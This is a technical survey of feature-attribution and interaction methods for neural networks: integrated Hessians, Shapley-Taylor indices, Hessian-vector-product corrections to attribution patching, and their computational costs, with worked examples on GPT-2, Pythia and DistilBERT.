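Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think so, at least by one reasonable standard. They define a pure interaction of a group of inputs as a function that depends on exactly those inputs and is zero whenever any of them has its baseline value. Every function splits into such parts in only one way. With a zero baseline, for example, a + bx₁² + c sin x₂ + dx₁x₂² consists of a constant, one part for x₁, one for x₂, and the pure interaction dx₁x₂². To find the part for a pair, we add up four outputs of the model:

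F(both inputs at their final values) − F(only i) − F(only j) + F(baseline)

Integrated Hessians fail the "baseline test", which requires that a method for scoring pairs of inputs not credit a pure interaction between two inputs to either input alone.

The Shapley-Taylor index passes this test. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) treats each input as present or absent. When the index covers inputs and pairs, an input's own score is the change in output when only that input moves away from the baseline, which is an exact effect. To score a pair, the method takes an ordering of all the inputs, switches on those that come before both members of the pair, and calculates the same four-term difference as above. The pair's score is the average over all orderings. For x₁x₂, the pair receives the whole change in output.

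The older Shapley interaction index also gives the pair a score of 1, but it keeps the ordinary Shapley values of ½ as the scores for single inputs, so the scores add up to 2 and violate completeness. According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), it is the only index with these single scores that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and a recursive axiom. That axiom defines the score of a pair as one input's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent.

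| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | ½ | ½ | 1 | 2 |

One can argue that integrated Hessians measure what they were designed to measure. The integrated gradient of x₁ is ½x₁x₂, which depends equally on both inputs, so x₁ is responsible for half of its own score. On this view, the problem is the name "main effect", which suggests an effect that x₁ would have by itself.

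Janizek and colleagues also defend integrated Hessians on the grounds that their pair scores are tied to the attributions of single inputs, which is true because each row adds up to an integrated gradient. But they are wrong that the Shapley-Taylor index has no such link to Shapley values. An input's Shapley value equals its own Shapley-Taylor score plus half of its pair scores. For a pure interaction of m inputs, the Shapley value gives each input 1/m of the interaction. The Shapley-Taylor index divides the interaction equally among the m(m−1)/2 pairs, and each input belongs to m−1 of these, so half of its pair scores is also 1/m. Linearity extends the result to all functions.

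Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a fix called the augmented integrated Hessian. It assigns every single and pairwise part directly to the input or pair it belongs to, and applies integrated Hessians only to interactions of three or more inputs. This passes the baseline test, but the rows no longer add up to integrated gradients. For x₁x₂², the pair would receive 1, and splitting that equally gives each input ½, whereas integrated gradients gives ⅓ and ⅔. The method also requires the model's output for every pair of inputs placed on an otherwise blank baseline, which brings back the artificial mixtures that the straight line avoids. If the model has only two inputs, nothing remains to integrate, and the method reduces to the four-term difference.

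That difference, or an index based on it, is therefore a better measure of how much of an output change needs both inputs together. For any product of powers, the pair score of an integrated Hessian understates this amount. The size of the error depends on the exponents, so the score can also rank two pairs in the wrong order.

Interactions of three inputs are harder to assign, because a method limited to pairs has no entry for them. For x₁x₂x₃ from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), integrated Hessians give 2/9 to each pair and 1/9 to each input, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives ⅓ to each pair and nothing to single inputs. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes that the Shapley-Taylor index favours interactions of the highest order it covers. A third method, sum of powers, also gives everything to the pairs, but in proportion to the sum of each pair's exponents. For x₁²x₂x₃, it gives ⅜ to each of the two pairs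 that include x₁ and ¼ to the remaining pair.

### Does any theorem single out integrated Hessians?

Sarpong and Commey state that integrated Hessians are the only second-order attribution consistent with the axioms of integrated gradients, and cite Theorem 1 of Janizek and colleagues, but neither the journal version nor the preprint by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) claims uniqueness. In both versions, Theorem 1 bounds the number of points needed to approximate the integrals in a smoothed one-layer network. The only other theorem in the journal version concerns a rival method.

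Sarpong and Commey also cite a "Theorem 5" that supposedly relates integrated Hessians to the Shapley-Taylor index, but there is no such theorem. They describe the index as a sampling approximation of the integrated Hessian. It can't be, because for the product x₁x₂ the index gives the pair a score of 1 and the integrated Hessian gives ½, and more sampling would not remove the difference.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for functions equal to their Taylor series, integrated Hessians are the only method that is linear, divides products of powers by the rule above, and gives scores for Taylor approximations that approach the scores for the function itself. However, the theorem assumes the rule for products. If it assumed the augmented version's rule instead, the augmented version would be the only such method, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer integrated Hessians.

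### XOR and the trouble with ReLUs

Janizek and colleagues illustrate integrated Hessians with a network trained to compute XOR. With a baseline of (0, 0), the input (1, 1) has the same output as the baseline, and integrated gradients give both of its features a score of zero, as they would if the input were the baseline itself. The integrated Hessian of (1, 1) has entries of 5.48 for each feature with itself and −5.48 for the two features together. Each feature alone would raise the output, and the negative interaction cancels the increase.

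The trained network is also flat around all four possible inputs, so a method that uses the Hessian at the input gets only zeros and misses the interaction. Integrating the Hessian along the path solves this problem, just as integrated gradients solve it for slopes.

Integrating along the path doesn't help if the second derivatives are zero everywhere on it. This happens in ReLU networks, which consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. The second derivatives are zero within each piece and undefined at the kinks. Software returns zero in both cases, so every measured interaction is zero.

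A small example shows how much gets lost. The function F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) works as an AND gate on inputs of 0 and 1. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), it stays at 0 until halfway and then rises to 1. If we set all second derivatives to zero, the pair score is 0 and each main effect is

∫ from ½ to 1 of (−ln t) dt ≈ 0.15

The total is 0.31, although the output rises by 1. The missing 0.69 belongs to the kink.

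The remedy is to replace every ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

softplus(x) = (1/s) × ln(1 + e^(sx))

Here, s sets how sharply softplus bends. (Both versions of the paper print the exponent with a minus sign, which would make the function fall as x rises.) The second derivative of softplus is a narrow bump around zero whose area is 1 however sharp the bend, so the integral can include the kink's effect. In the example, a very sharp softplus raises each main effect to about 0.33 and gives each of the two pair entries about 0.17, so the four entries now add up to 1.

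The trained weights stay the same, so the network needs no retraining. Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that the substitution changes a network's outputs and integrated gradients very little. A smaller s makes the bump wider and easier to integrate with few points, but moves the smoothed network further from the original. Networks with GELU activations, including many language models, are already smooth and don't need the substitution.

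Smoothing only helps with kinks that the path crosses. For min(x₁, x₂) from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the straight-line path touches the kink at x₁ = x₂ only at its start. The integrated Hessian is therefore 1 for x₁ with itself and 0 for every other entry, and sharp smoothing barely changes these values. Yet the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is 1, since the output rises from 0 to 1 when both inputs move but stays at 0 when only one does. So a pair score of zero does not prove that two inputs act independently.

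### Tests with known interactions

Comparing methods requires a model whose interactions are known. Janizek and colleagues generated data with 10 independent, normally distributed features. The label was a weighted sum of 20 terms, each depending on a different one of the 45 possible pairs of features. They repeated the experiment with five kinds of term: the hyperbolic tangent of the sum of two features, the cosine of the sum, the product, the maximum and the minimum. A small ReLU network learned to predict the labels, explaining over 99% of their variance.

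The test was a version of Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which normally deletes the highest-scoring features before retraining. Deleting features would not work for interactions because it also removes their individual effects. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, the only interaction is between x₃ and x₄, but deleting x₁ and x₂ would increase the error far more. The researchers instead left the features intact and changed the label, multiplying its term for the highest-ranked pair by random noise. They retrained the network five times at every stage. The better a method ranks the pairs, the faster the error should grow.

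They compared integrated Hessians with six other methods:

- The input Hessian takes second derivatives at the input only.
- Neural Interaction Detection looks for interactions in the weights of the first layer and gives one ranking for the whole data set.
- Contextual Decomposition splits the signal in each layer into a part that comes from the chosen features and a remainder.
- ArchDetect squares four-term differences and averages them over two settings of the other features, so its scores have no sign.
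- The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index average four-term differences over many settings.

Integrated Hessians outperformed the first four methods on all five kinds of term and tied with the two Shapley indices. The preprint compared only four rivals, and its text stated that integrated Hessians outperformed all of them on every kind of term, although a caption made an exception for the Shapley interaction index. The journal version corrected this. The Shapley indices take far more computation, so tying with them is still a good result.

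But the test is a weak check on the size of the scores. With a zero baseline, the pair score for a product xᵢxⱼ is half of the Shapley-Taylor score, and halving all scores leaves their order unchanged. The formulas predict a tie on products, and the tie doesn't show which method divides credit correctly. The noise also affects a whole term, including any separate effects of its two features. The cosine term is largest when both features are zero, where neither has moved from a zero baseline and there is no interaction to find.

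In a more direct comparison in the preprint, Janizek and colleagues used five features and measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true interactions, once for products and once for minima and maxima. Integrated Hessians consistently did better than the other methods. It also passed two sanity checks. The correlation with the original interaction scores fell to zero when the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, and also when they trained on shuffled labels.

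Integrated Hessians also depend on the choice of baseline. Expected Hessians average the scores over many baselines, just as expected gradients do. On data with multiplicative interactions, expected Hessians found the important pairs faster than integrated Hessians with a single baseline, whether that baseline contained the lowest observed value of each feature or random values. Baselines from the training data worked better than random combinations of feature values.

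### What the scores show in trained models

Janizek and colleagues also applied the method to DistilBERT, a small language model they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used zero embeddings as the baseline and summed the scores over the numbers that represent each word.

For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence. A simpler convolutional network, trained from scratch, predicted a negative one with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, which suggests that the model had learned how negation works. In the convolutional network, most interactions were negative, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". This is consistent with DistilBERT's higher overall accuracy, 91% against 82%, but one example isn't enough to establish that negation explains the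 difference.

In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the word "painfully" had a negative attribution but a strong positive interaction with "funny". In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", each adjective interacted negatively with "movie" but positively with the other adjectives. The positive interactions between adjectives reflect saturation. DistilBERT was already 99.8% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, and further adjectives barely changed this, so each one contributed less than it would have alone. Likewise, the two inputs of the OR gate can replace each other, and their interaction has the opposite sign to their individual effects.

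Other scores are harder to explain. "This" and "english" interacted positively in one review, and "a" and "good" negatively in another. The researchers suggest that gaps in the training data or interactions among more than two words may be responsible. In a sentence that praised a director's work with a "mainly nonprofessional cast", the word "nonprofessional" had a negative main effect but a positive attribution overall, which they explain by its context. Main effects also include part of every interaction, so the word's effect without that context could differ from its main effect.

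Only one of the applications compares a learned interaction with a measured one. A network predicted how cancer cells from leukaemia patients respond to pairs of drugs, and integrated Hessians showed a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin. The researchers then used data on the response to each drug alone, which had not been given to the network, to identify the samples in which the two drugs reinforced each other. The interaction scores were higher in those samples than in the rest (p = 0.0002). The preprint warns that such scores describe the model and not necessarily the process that generated the data, because a network can learn spurious relationships.

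### Interactions of three or more inputs

We can apply integrated gradients more than twice. Janizek and colleagues mentioned this but did not pursue it. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) developed it into a general theory in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. They treat attribution to input i as an operator Aᵢ, a rule that turns one function into another. AᵢF is the integrated gradient, AᵢAⱼF is the integrated Hessian and AᵢAⱼAₖF is a third-order attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had defined the same scores for any order two years earlier, in an appendix.

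The relation between orders stays simple. If we add up the third-order scores over one of the three inputs, we get the integrated Hessian, and another summation gives the integrated gradient. For three different inputs, the double integral becomes a triple one, which again reduces to a single integral:

AᵢAⱼAₖF = δᵢδⱼδₖ × ∫₀¹ ½t²(ln t)² ∂³F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ∂xₖ (x′ + tδ) dt

For x₁x₂x₃ from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), this integral is 1/27. The three inputs can appear in six orders, so the triple receives 6/27, or 22%, of a change that requires all three. The pairs together receive 67% and the single inputs 11%. The triple's share is smaller than the pair's share at second order, which was half.

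Raising the order gradually corrects the interaction scores of small groups of inputs. At third order, x₁x₂ has eight entries of ⅛, and six of them involve both inputs, so the pair receives ¾ instead of the ½ it receives at second order. At fourth order it receives ⅞. However, the number of entries for a model with n inputs grows from n² to n³ and n⁴.

Butler and colleagues tested the theory on 500 samples from a known function of eight features:

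3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

They fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to noisy values of this function and calculated scores of all three orders. The second-order scores linked the right features, and the third-order scores recovered the expected groups. Only third-order scores can distinguish a triple such as x₁x₂x₃ from three separate pairs, because both produce positive second-order scores for all three pairs. They compared the results visually and did not measure the error.

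Another example uses the predicted prices of three houses in Taipei. The single-input attributions differed between houses, but the second-order scores formed similar networks, in which the distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and the latitude acted together. Nobody knows the true interactions in house prices, so this example can suggest groups of features worth examining but cannot confirm them.

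## Does second-order information correct the linear estimate?

Second derivatives describe interactions, and they also describe much of what attribution patching gets wrong. Zhang and Wang split its error, the exact effect minus the linear estimate, into two parts:

E = Δ − ∇M·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H is the Hessian at the original activation a, and the remainder Φ contains all terms of third and higher order. For example, if M(a) = a³ and a changes from 1 to 2, M increases by 7, but attribution patching gives 3. The error of 4 consists of a quadratic term of 3 and a remainder of 1.

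The remainder is small if the Hessian changes slowly along the path. If it changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, then

|Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. Halving the shift therefore reduces the quadratic term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. For a³, the second derivative 6a changes at a rate of 6, so the bound is 1, which is exactly the remainder.

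Nobody knows L₃ for a language model in advance. Zhang and Wang estimated it by probing the Hessian at three points on each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of the combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can miss the stretch where the Hessian changes fastest, so the failures don't contradict the theorem, but they do mean that the bound can't guarantee an estimate's accuracy in practice.

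### Computing the quadratic term

An activation with 768 numbers has a Hessian with almost 590,000 entries. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives the quadratic term without computing them all:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient ∇M, and keep a record of how the program computed it.
2. Multiply the gradient by the shift, which gives the single number ∇M·δ.
3. Run a second backward pass to differentiate this number with respect to a, holding δ fixed. The result is Hδ.
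4. Multiply Hδ by δ and halve the product.

Adding the second-order correction to the linear estimate gives the HVP-corrected estimate, whose only error is Φ. For a³, the correction raises the estimate from 3 to 6.

The correction can also fall well short. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 has an exact effect of 0.765 on the indirect-object task, which makes it the seventh most important of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gives it 0.174 and rank 27. The quadratic term from the HVP adds 0.230, bringing the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12, so a researcher who checks the top 20 heads would now find it. Zhang and Wang call the quadratic term dominant, but for this head it is smaller than the remaining error of 0.361.

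### When one correction overshoots

Large shifts can make the corrected estimate worse than the uncorrected one. For example, M(a) = 1 − e⁻ᵃ rises quickly at first and then levels off, increasing by 0.95 between 0 and 3. The slope at 0 is 1 and the second derivative is −1, so the linear estimate is 3 and the HVP-corrected estimate is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. The correction is in the right direction but overshoots so far that the estimate has the wrong sign and a larger error. Adding the third-order term would bring the estimate back to 3.

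Similarly, on the indirect-object task with Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error for the most important heads. A third-order Taylor expansion also failed there.

Zhang and Wang's remedy, multi-step HVP (MS-HVP), divides the shift into K equal steps. At the start of each step, it computes a new gradient and a new quadratic term:

Σₖ₌₁ᴷ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], with aₖ = a + ((k − 1)/K)δ

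Each step is K times shorter than the whole shift, so the bound on its remainder is K³ times smaller. The remainders from all K steps therefore add up to at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). In the example, three steps give 0.75, six give 0.91 and twelve give 0.94, and each doubling reduces the error to roughly a quarter.

As K grows, the sum of the quadratic terms in MS-HVP shrinks towards zero, and the remaining sum approaches the component's integrated gradient on its isolated path. The Hessian corrects for the error from using the slope at the start of each step for the whole step. For example, a³ increases by 7 as a goes from 1 to 2. With five equal steps, using only the starting slopes gives 6.12, and adding the quadratic terms gives 6.96.

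Taking the slope in the middle of each step also gives an error that shrinks as 1/K², with a smaller constant and no second derivatives. Ten midpoint slopes require ten backward passes, as do five steps of MS-HVP, but they give 6.9975. The error is 0.0025 instead of 0.04, or 16 times smaller. For other smooth metrics, the ratio approaches 16 as the steps become short. So the 1/K² rate is no reason to prefer MS-HVP, and any comparison with integrated gradients depends heavily on where along the path the gradients are evaluated.

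### The reliability score

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score of a component as

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

which is the size of the quadratic term relative to the linear estimate. Despite its name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 means that the missing curvature is as large as the estimate itself and could even reverse its sign. The researchers divide by the linear estimate because dividing by the exact effect would require the measurement that the score is meant to save.

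They prove that the relative error |E|/|∇M·δ| lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R, where

α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|)

is the bound on the remainder divided by the quadratic term, and has to be below 1. For a³ between 1 and 2, R is 1 and α is ⅓, so the relative error can be at most 4/3, which is its actual value. For the head in layer 4, R is 1.32 but the actual relative error is 3.4. The score rightly marks the head as suspect but understates the problem.

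A low score is harder to trust, because it uses derivatives only at the start point. Consider the logistic curve M(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). At a = 0, its slope is ¼ and its second derivative is zero. For a shift of 6, the linear estimate is 1.5 and R is 0, a perfect score, but the exact effect is 0.50, a third of the estimate. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a nonzero quadratic term, and near this case α is so large that the theorem gives no useful bound.

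Zhang and Wang tested the score on heads and neurons of Pythia-410M. Flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were unreliable. The score separated good estimates from bad ones with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC exceeded 0.97 in all models tested once they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest shifts, or the quarter with the smallest effects. Those components matter least, and relative error can easily be large when the effect is tiny.

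The proposed workflow computes R for every component and applies the HVP correction only where R exceeds a threshold. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2, this captured 91% of the improvement with 26% of the computation needed to correct every head. But R contains δᵀHδ, the same quantity as the correction, so once R has been computed exactly, correcting the estimate takes one addition, and leaving some components uncorrected saves nothing. The 26% figure therefore can't include computing R exactly for every head. Selection makes more sense if the flagged components are then evaluated with a more accurate method, such as MS-HVP or an exact measurement.

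### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and that earlier corrections failed because they accounted only for the patched component. Their main evidence comes from MLP neurons, which take an input z and output f(z), where f is a smooth function such as GELU. They compared the local curvature, f″(z), with the second derivative of the metric M with respect to z. Across three model families, the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger than f″(z), and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using ½f″(z)δ² as a correction produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

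This comparison doesn't separate the two sources of curvature. If G describes how M depends on the neuron's output, then M = G(f(z)), and the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = G′ × f″(z) + G″ × f′(z)²

The first term comes from the neuron's own curvature and the second from curvature further downstream. The local contribution is therefore G′ × f″(z), but the test leaves out G′. If everything after the neuron were linear with a slope of 10, the network's curvature would be ten times f″(z), even though all of it came from the neuron. G′ also differs from neuron to neuron, which lowers the correlation. Without G′, ½f″(z)δ² estimates an error in the neuron's output, which isn't in the same units as M.

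Another experiment by Zhang and Wang is a better test. Replacing z with z + δ has the same effect on the network as replacing f(z) with f(z + δ), since z influences the network only through f. But the linear estimates for the two replacements differ, because only the first has to approximate f by a straight line. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when they patched before f and 4% when they patched after it. In the larger Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35% and 6%. So for neurons patched before f, most of the error comes from f.

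The argument fits attention heads much better. Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which enters the residual stream through a linear map, so all the curvature must come from later layers. In GPT-2 small, their median estimate of L₃ fell from 0.065 for heads in the first layer to 0.0001 for heads in the last, which have the fewest layers after them. Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend. The HVP doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because differentiating M twice captures curvature from both sources.

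Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, and proposed a fix for each. The first involves the attention weights, which determine how much a head reads from each earlier token. The head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that sum to 1. If one weight is already close to 1, a small change in its key or query barely moves it, so the gradient is nearly zero even though fully replacing the key or query can send the weight to 0.

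Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly with the replaced key or query, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of M with respect to them. When only one key changes, its weight follows the logistic curve. Suppose that M equals this weight and that a falls from 6 to −6:

| Estimate | Change in M |
|---|---|
| Exact effect | −0.995 |
| Attribution patching | −0.03 |
| HVP-corrected | −0.21 |
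| Recomputed attention weight | −0.995 |

The HVP recovers only about a fifth of the effect because the curve has little slope or curvature at the start point. The recomputed weight is exact here because everything after it is linear. In a real network, recomputing the weight would miss any curvature further downstream, so the two corrections address different errors.

Recomputing the softmax captures its whole response, not just the second-order part, although Zhang and Wang list this method among those that use only local curvature. They describe their reimplementation as linearizing the softmax in the backward pass, which is a different operation. They also compared the methods on head outputs, which come after the softmax, whereas the fix applies to keys and queries.

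The second problem is that direct and indirect effects can cancel. Suppose a component raises M by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for an exact effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate puts the indirect part at −0.99, the total is 0.01, a tenth of the exact effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves only the direct effect in the estimate, which makes the component harder to overlook. The average is a score for ranking components and does not estimate the exact effect. The reliability score would also flag this component if the missing 0.09 is mostly quadratic, because 0.09 is nine times the linear estimate of 0.01.

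### A quarter or a half?

Integrated Hessians also add up second derivatives along a path, so Zhang and Wang tested them as a correction. Integrated Hessians did worse than MS-HVP on all nine tasks. The proposed explanation is that they give δᵀHδ a weight of ¼, while a second-order Taylor correction needs ½.

The ¼ is correct if the Hessian is constant, because the factor αβ in the integrated Hessian averages ½ × ½ over the two integrations. Zhang and Wang instead print the integral of 2t(1 − t), which equals ⅓. The ¼ applies to only one part of the score, since the entry of a variable with itself also has a first-order part, which averages the slope over the path instead of taking it at the start.

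A metric with slope 1 at the start, a constant second derivative of −1 and a shift of 1 shows the difference. At fraction t of the path, the slope is 1 − t and M has risen by t − ½t², so the exact effect is 0.5. The first-order part of the integrated Hessian weights the slope by −ln t:

∫₀¹ (−ln t)(1 − t) dt = 1 − ¼ = ¾

| Estimate | First-order part | Second-order part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | none | 1 |
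| HVP-corrected | 1 | −½ | 0.5 |
| Linear estimate plus second-order part of the integrated Hessian | 1 | −¼ | 0.75 |
| Full integrated Hessian | ¾ | −¼ | 0.5 |

The full integrated Hessian gives the exact effect in this example and in others. Janizek and colleagues proved that if a variable interacts with no other, its entry equals its integrated gradient, which on an isolated path equals the exact effect. If an activation consists of many numbers, the entries for all pairs of these numbers add up to the same total.

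The shortfall comes from a truncated version that takes the slope at the start point and adds a second-order term designed for a different first-order term. Zhang and Wang's explanation fits this version. On a quadratic metric, the truncated version removes exactly half of the linear estimate's error.

Doubling the second-order part would repair the truncated version only for a constant Hessian. In general, Taylor's theorem gives the error of the linear estimate as

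E = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(a + tδ)δ dt

The weight 1 − t is largest at the start of the path, but the weight in the integrated Hessian, −t ln t, is zero there. For a³ as a goes from 1 to 2, the truncated version gives 5.17, and doubling its second-order part gives 7.33. The full integrated Hessian gives the exact effect, 4.83 + 2.17 = 7.

Even the truncated version is less likely to overshoot than a single HVP, because it averages the Hessian over the path. In Zhang and Wang's tests, integrated Hessians had a smaller error than the single HVP on the indirect-object task with both GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. But integrated Hessians aren't necessary for estimating the effect of a single component, because the full version only reproduces the integrated gradient, which requires no second derivatives. Zhang and Wang are right that finding interactions and correcting estimates are different goals.

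### One product for all components

The HVP correction as described so far needs a separate second backward pass for every component. That usually takes more computation than the forward pass that would measure the effect exactly, so the correction saves work only if components share passes. Zhang and Wang describe a batched version that does this. It joins the shifts of all components into one long vector δ, computes Hδ once, and multiplies each component's section of the result by that component's shift. For component i, this gives

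δᵢᵀ(Hδ)ᵢ = δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

where the sum runs over all other components j. The first term is the one the correction needs. The others are interactions, which play no part in the exact effect of component i.

If the metric is quadratic and all the components are in one layer, the batched score equals integrated gradients on the joint path. As the components move together along a straight line, the gradient for component i at fraction t is ∇ᵢM + t(Hδ)ᵢ, which averages to ∇ᵢM + ½(Hδ)ᵢ over the path. Multiplying this average by δᵢ gives the linear estimate plus half of the product above, so the score includes half of every interaction. This equal split follows from the exponent rule for products, which *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also derive.

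AND and OR gates show the consequence. Both inputs are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the baseline. Each score is for one input and is the same for both.

| Gate | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Separate HVP | Batched HVP | Integrated gradients, joint path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ |

The linear estimate was exact for both gates, and the batched correction made it wrong. Although the batched score doesn't estimate the exact effect, someone looking for redundant components might still prefer it because it gives credit to both inputs of the OR gate.

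Zhang and Wang's guarantee for selective correction doesn't cover it either. They assume that each component is patched on its own, and define its correction as cᵢ = ½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, using only the blocks on the diagonal of the Hessian. If we correct every component whose reliability score is at least τ, the sum of the estimates differs from the sum of the exact effects by at most

τ Σ |∇ᵢM·δᵢ| + ⅙ Σ L₃,ᵢ‖δᵢ‖³

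where the first sum covers the uncorrected components and the second covers all of them. The proof limits the error of each component separately, so the same bound also applies to the sum of the absolute errors. This is more useful than the published statement, since errors in a plain sum can cancel.

With batched scores, the bound fails on the AND gate. The diagonal terms are zero, so the true reliability scores are zero and neither input needs correcting. But the batched product gives both inputs a score of ½, so with a threshold of 0.3, the workflow would change both estimates from −1 to −½. The bound on the error of the sum is then zero, because no uncorrected components remain and the cubic terms are zero, but the actual error is 1.

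If the components are in different layers, the joint product also counts part of the later component's shift twice. The change in the earlier component already causes that part, and adding both shifts at once includes it again.

The cross terms can be much larger than a head's own curvature term. In their later work on correcting estimates with exact measurements, Zhang and colleagues compared each head's own curvature term with the combined size of its cross terms (the square root of the sum of their squares). On the indirect-object task with Qwen3-8B, the median ratio of cross terms to own curvature was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77.2 for all 1,152. The ratio alone doesn't give the error of the final score, because a head's own curvature may be small compared with its linear estimate. But it does mean that a batched correction for a typical head could consist almost entirely of interactions.

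Random signs can remove the cross terms on average. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each component's shift by +1 or −1 at random, computed one joint product, and multiplied each component's result by its own sign again. The component's own term keeps its value because its sign is applied twice and cancels. Each cross term is multiplied by two independent signs, so it averages to zero over many such probes.

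The difficulty is the number of probes required. The noise after R probes is the combined size of the cross terms divided by √R. When the cross terms together are 77.2 times the size of the curvature term, it takes about 6,000 probes to reduce the noise to the size of the curvature term, whereas 1,152 separate products would give every head's term exactly. For 32 heads, reaching the same noise level takes about 34 probes, compared with 32 separate products for the exact terms. Zhang and colleagues ran only eight probes per prompt on 50 prompts, and used them to learn which heads tend to have large errors across a whole task.

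## What do the methods cost to run?

Scoring a model's components takes many passes through it. A backward pass takes one to two times as long as a forward pass. Some methods give each component its own passes, so the number of passes grows with the number of components, N. Batched methods score all components from the same few passes. Batching also mixes interactions into the scores, except in attribution patching, which uses only the gradient at one point.

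### Passes per prompt

The table counts passes for one prompt, excluding the forward pass on the baseline prompt, which most of the methods need to find the shifts. S is the number of points on an integration path, K is the number of steps in MS-HVP, and P is the number of parts that the layer-by-layer method handles in turn. The last column gives the total number of forward and backward passes for 1,024 components in 32 parts, with S = 10 and K = 5.

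| Method | Version | Forward | Backward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Separate | N + 1 | 0 | 1,025 + 0 |
| Integrated gradients, isolated paths | Separate | S×N | S×N | 10,240 + 10,240 |
| HVP | Separate | 1 | N + 1 | 1 + 1,025 |
| MS-HVP | Separate | K×N | 2K×N | 5,120 + 10,240 |
| Integrated Hessian of each component with itself | Separate | S×N | 2S×N | 10,240 + 20,480 |
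| Attribution patching | Batched | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| Integrated gradients, layer by layer | Batched within each part | S×P | S×P | 320 + 320 |
| Integrated gradients, one joint input path | Batched | S | S | 10 + 10 |
| HVP | Batched | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 |
| MS-HVP | Batched | K | 2K | 5 + 10 |
| Integrated Hessians, all pairs | Joint path, one product per component | S | S×(N + 1) | 10 + 10,250 |

Connections can be batched, as components can. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and EAP-IG needs one forward and one backward pass per mixture, however many edges the model has. Patching the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small one at a time would take 32,491 forward passes per prompt.

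Going layer by layer saves work only if each part contains many components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, ten points in each of the 12 layers take 120 forward and 120 backward passes, more work than the 145 forward passes of activation patching. Marks and colleagues used the method for sparse features, where the saving is large. As Hanna and colleagues describe it, the parts are the embeddings and each layer's attention heads, MLP and residual stream. Pythia-70M has six layers and therefore 19 parts, so ten points per part take 190 forward and 190 backward passes. Activation patching would need a forward pass for every feature that is active on either prompt.

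### When the estimate costs more than the measurement

The 1,024 components in the table's example are the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. With ten steps per head, integrated gradients on isolated paths takes 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang did not run it, but they estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task and call it infeasible at this scale. Their estimate implies roughly 4 seconds for each pair of forward and backward passes if a task has 50 prompts, or 1 second if it has 200.

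There is no need to compute the integrals, because patching every head directly gives the exact effects that they approximate and takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, plus one unpatched run for comparison. At the speed implied by the 25 GPU-days, patching would take 20 to 30 GPU-hours. Zhang and Wang must have measured the exact effects on Llama-3.1-8B themselves, since they report each method's error on the five heads where those effects are largest.

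The same holds for any model, because an isolated path with S points takes S forward and S backward passes for each component. Isolated paths are still useful as a reference for other estimates and for dividing one component's effect among the numbers in its activation.

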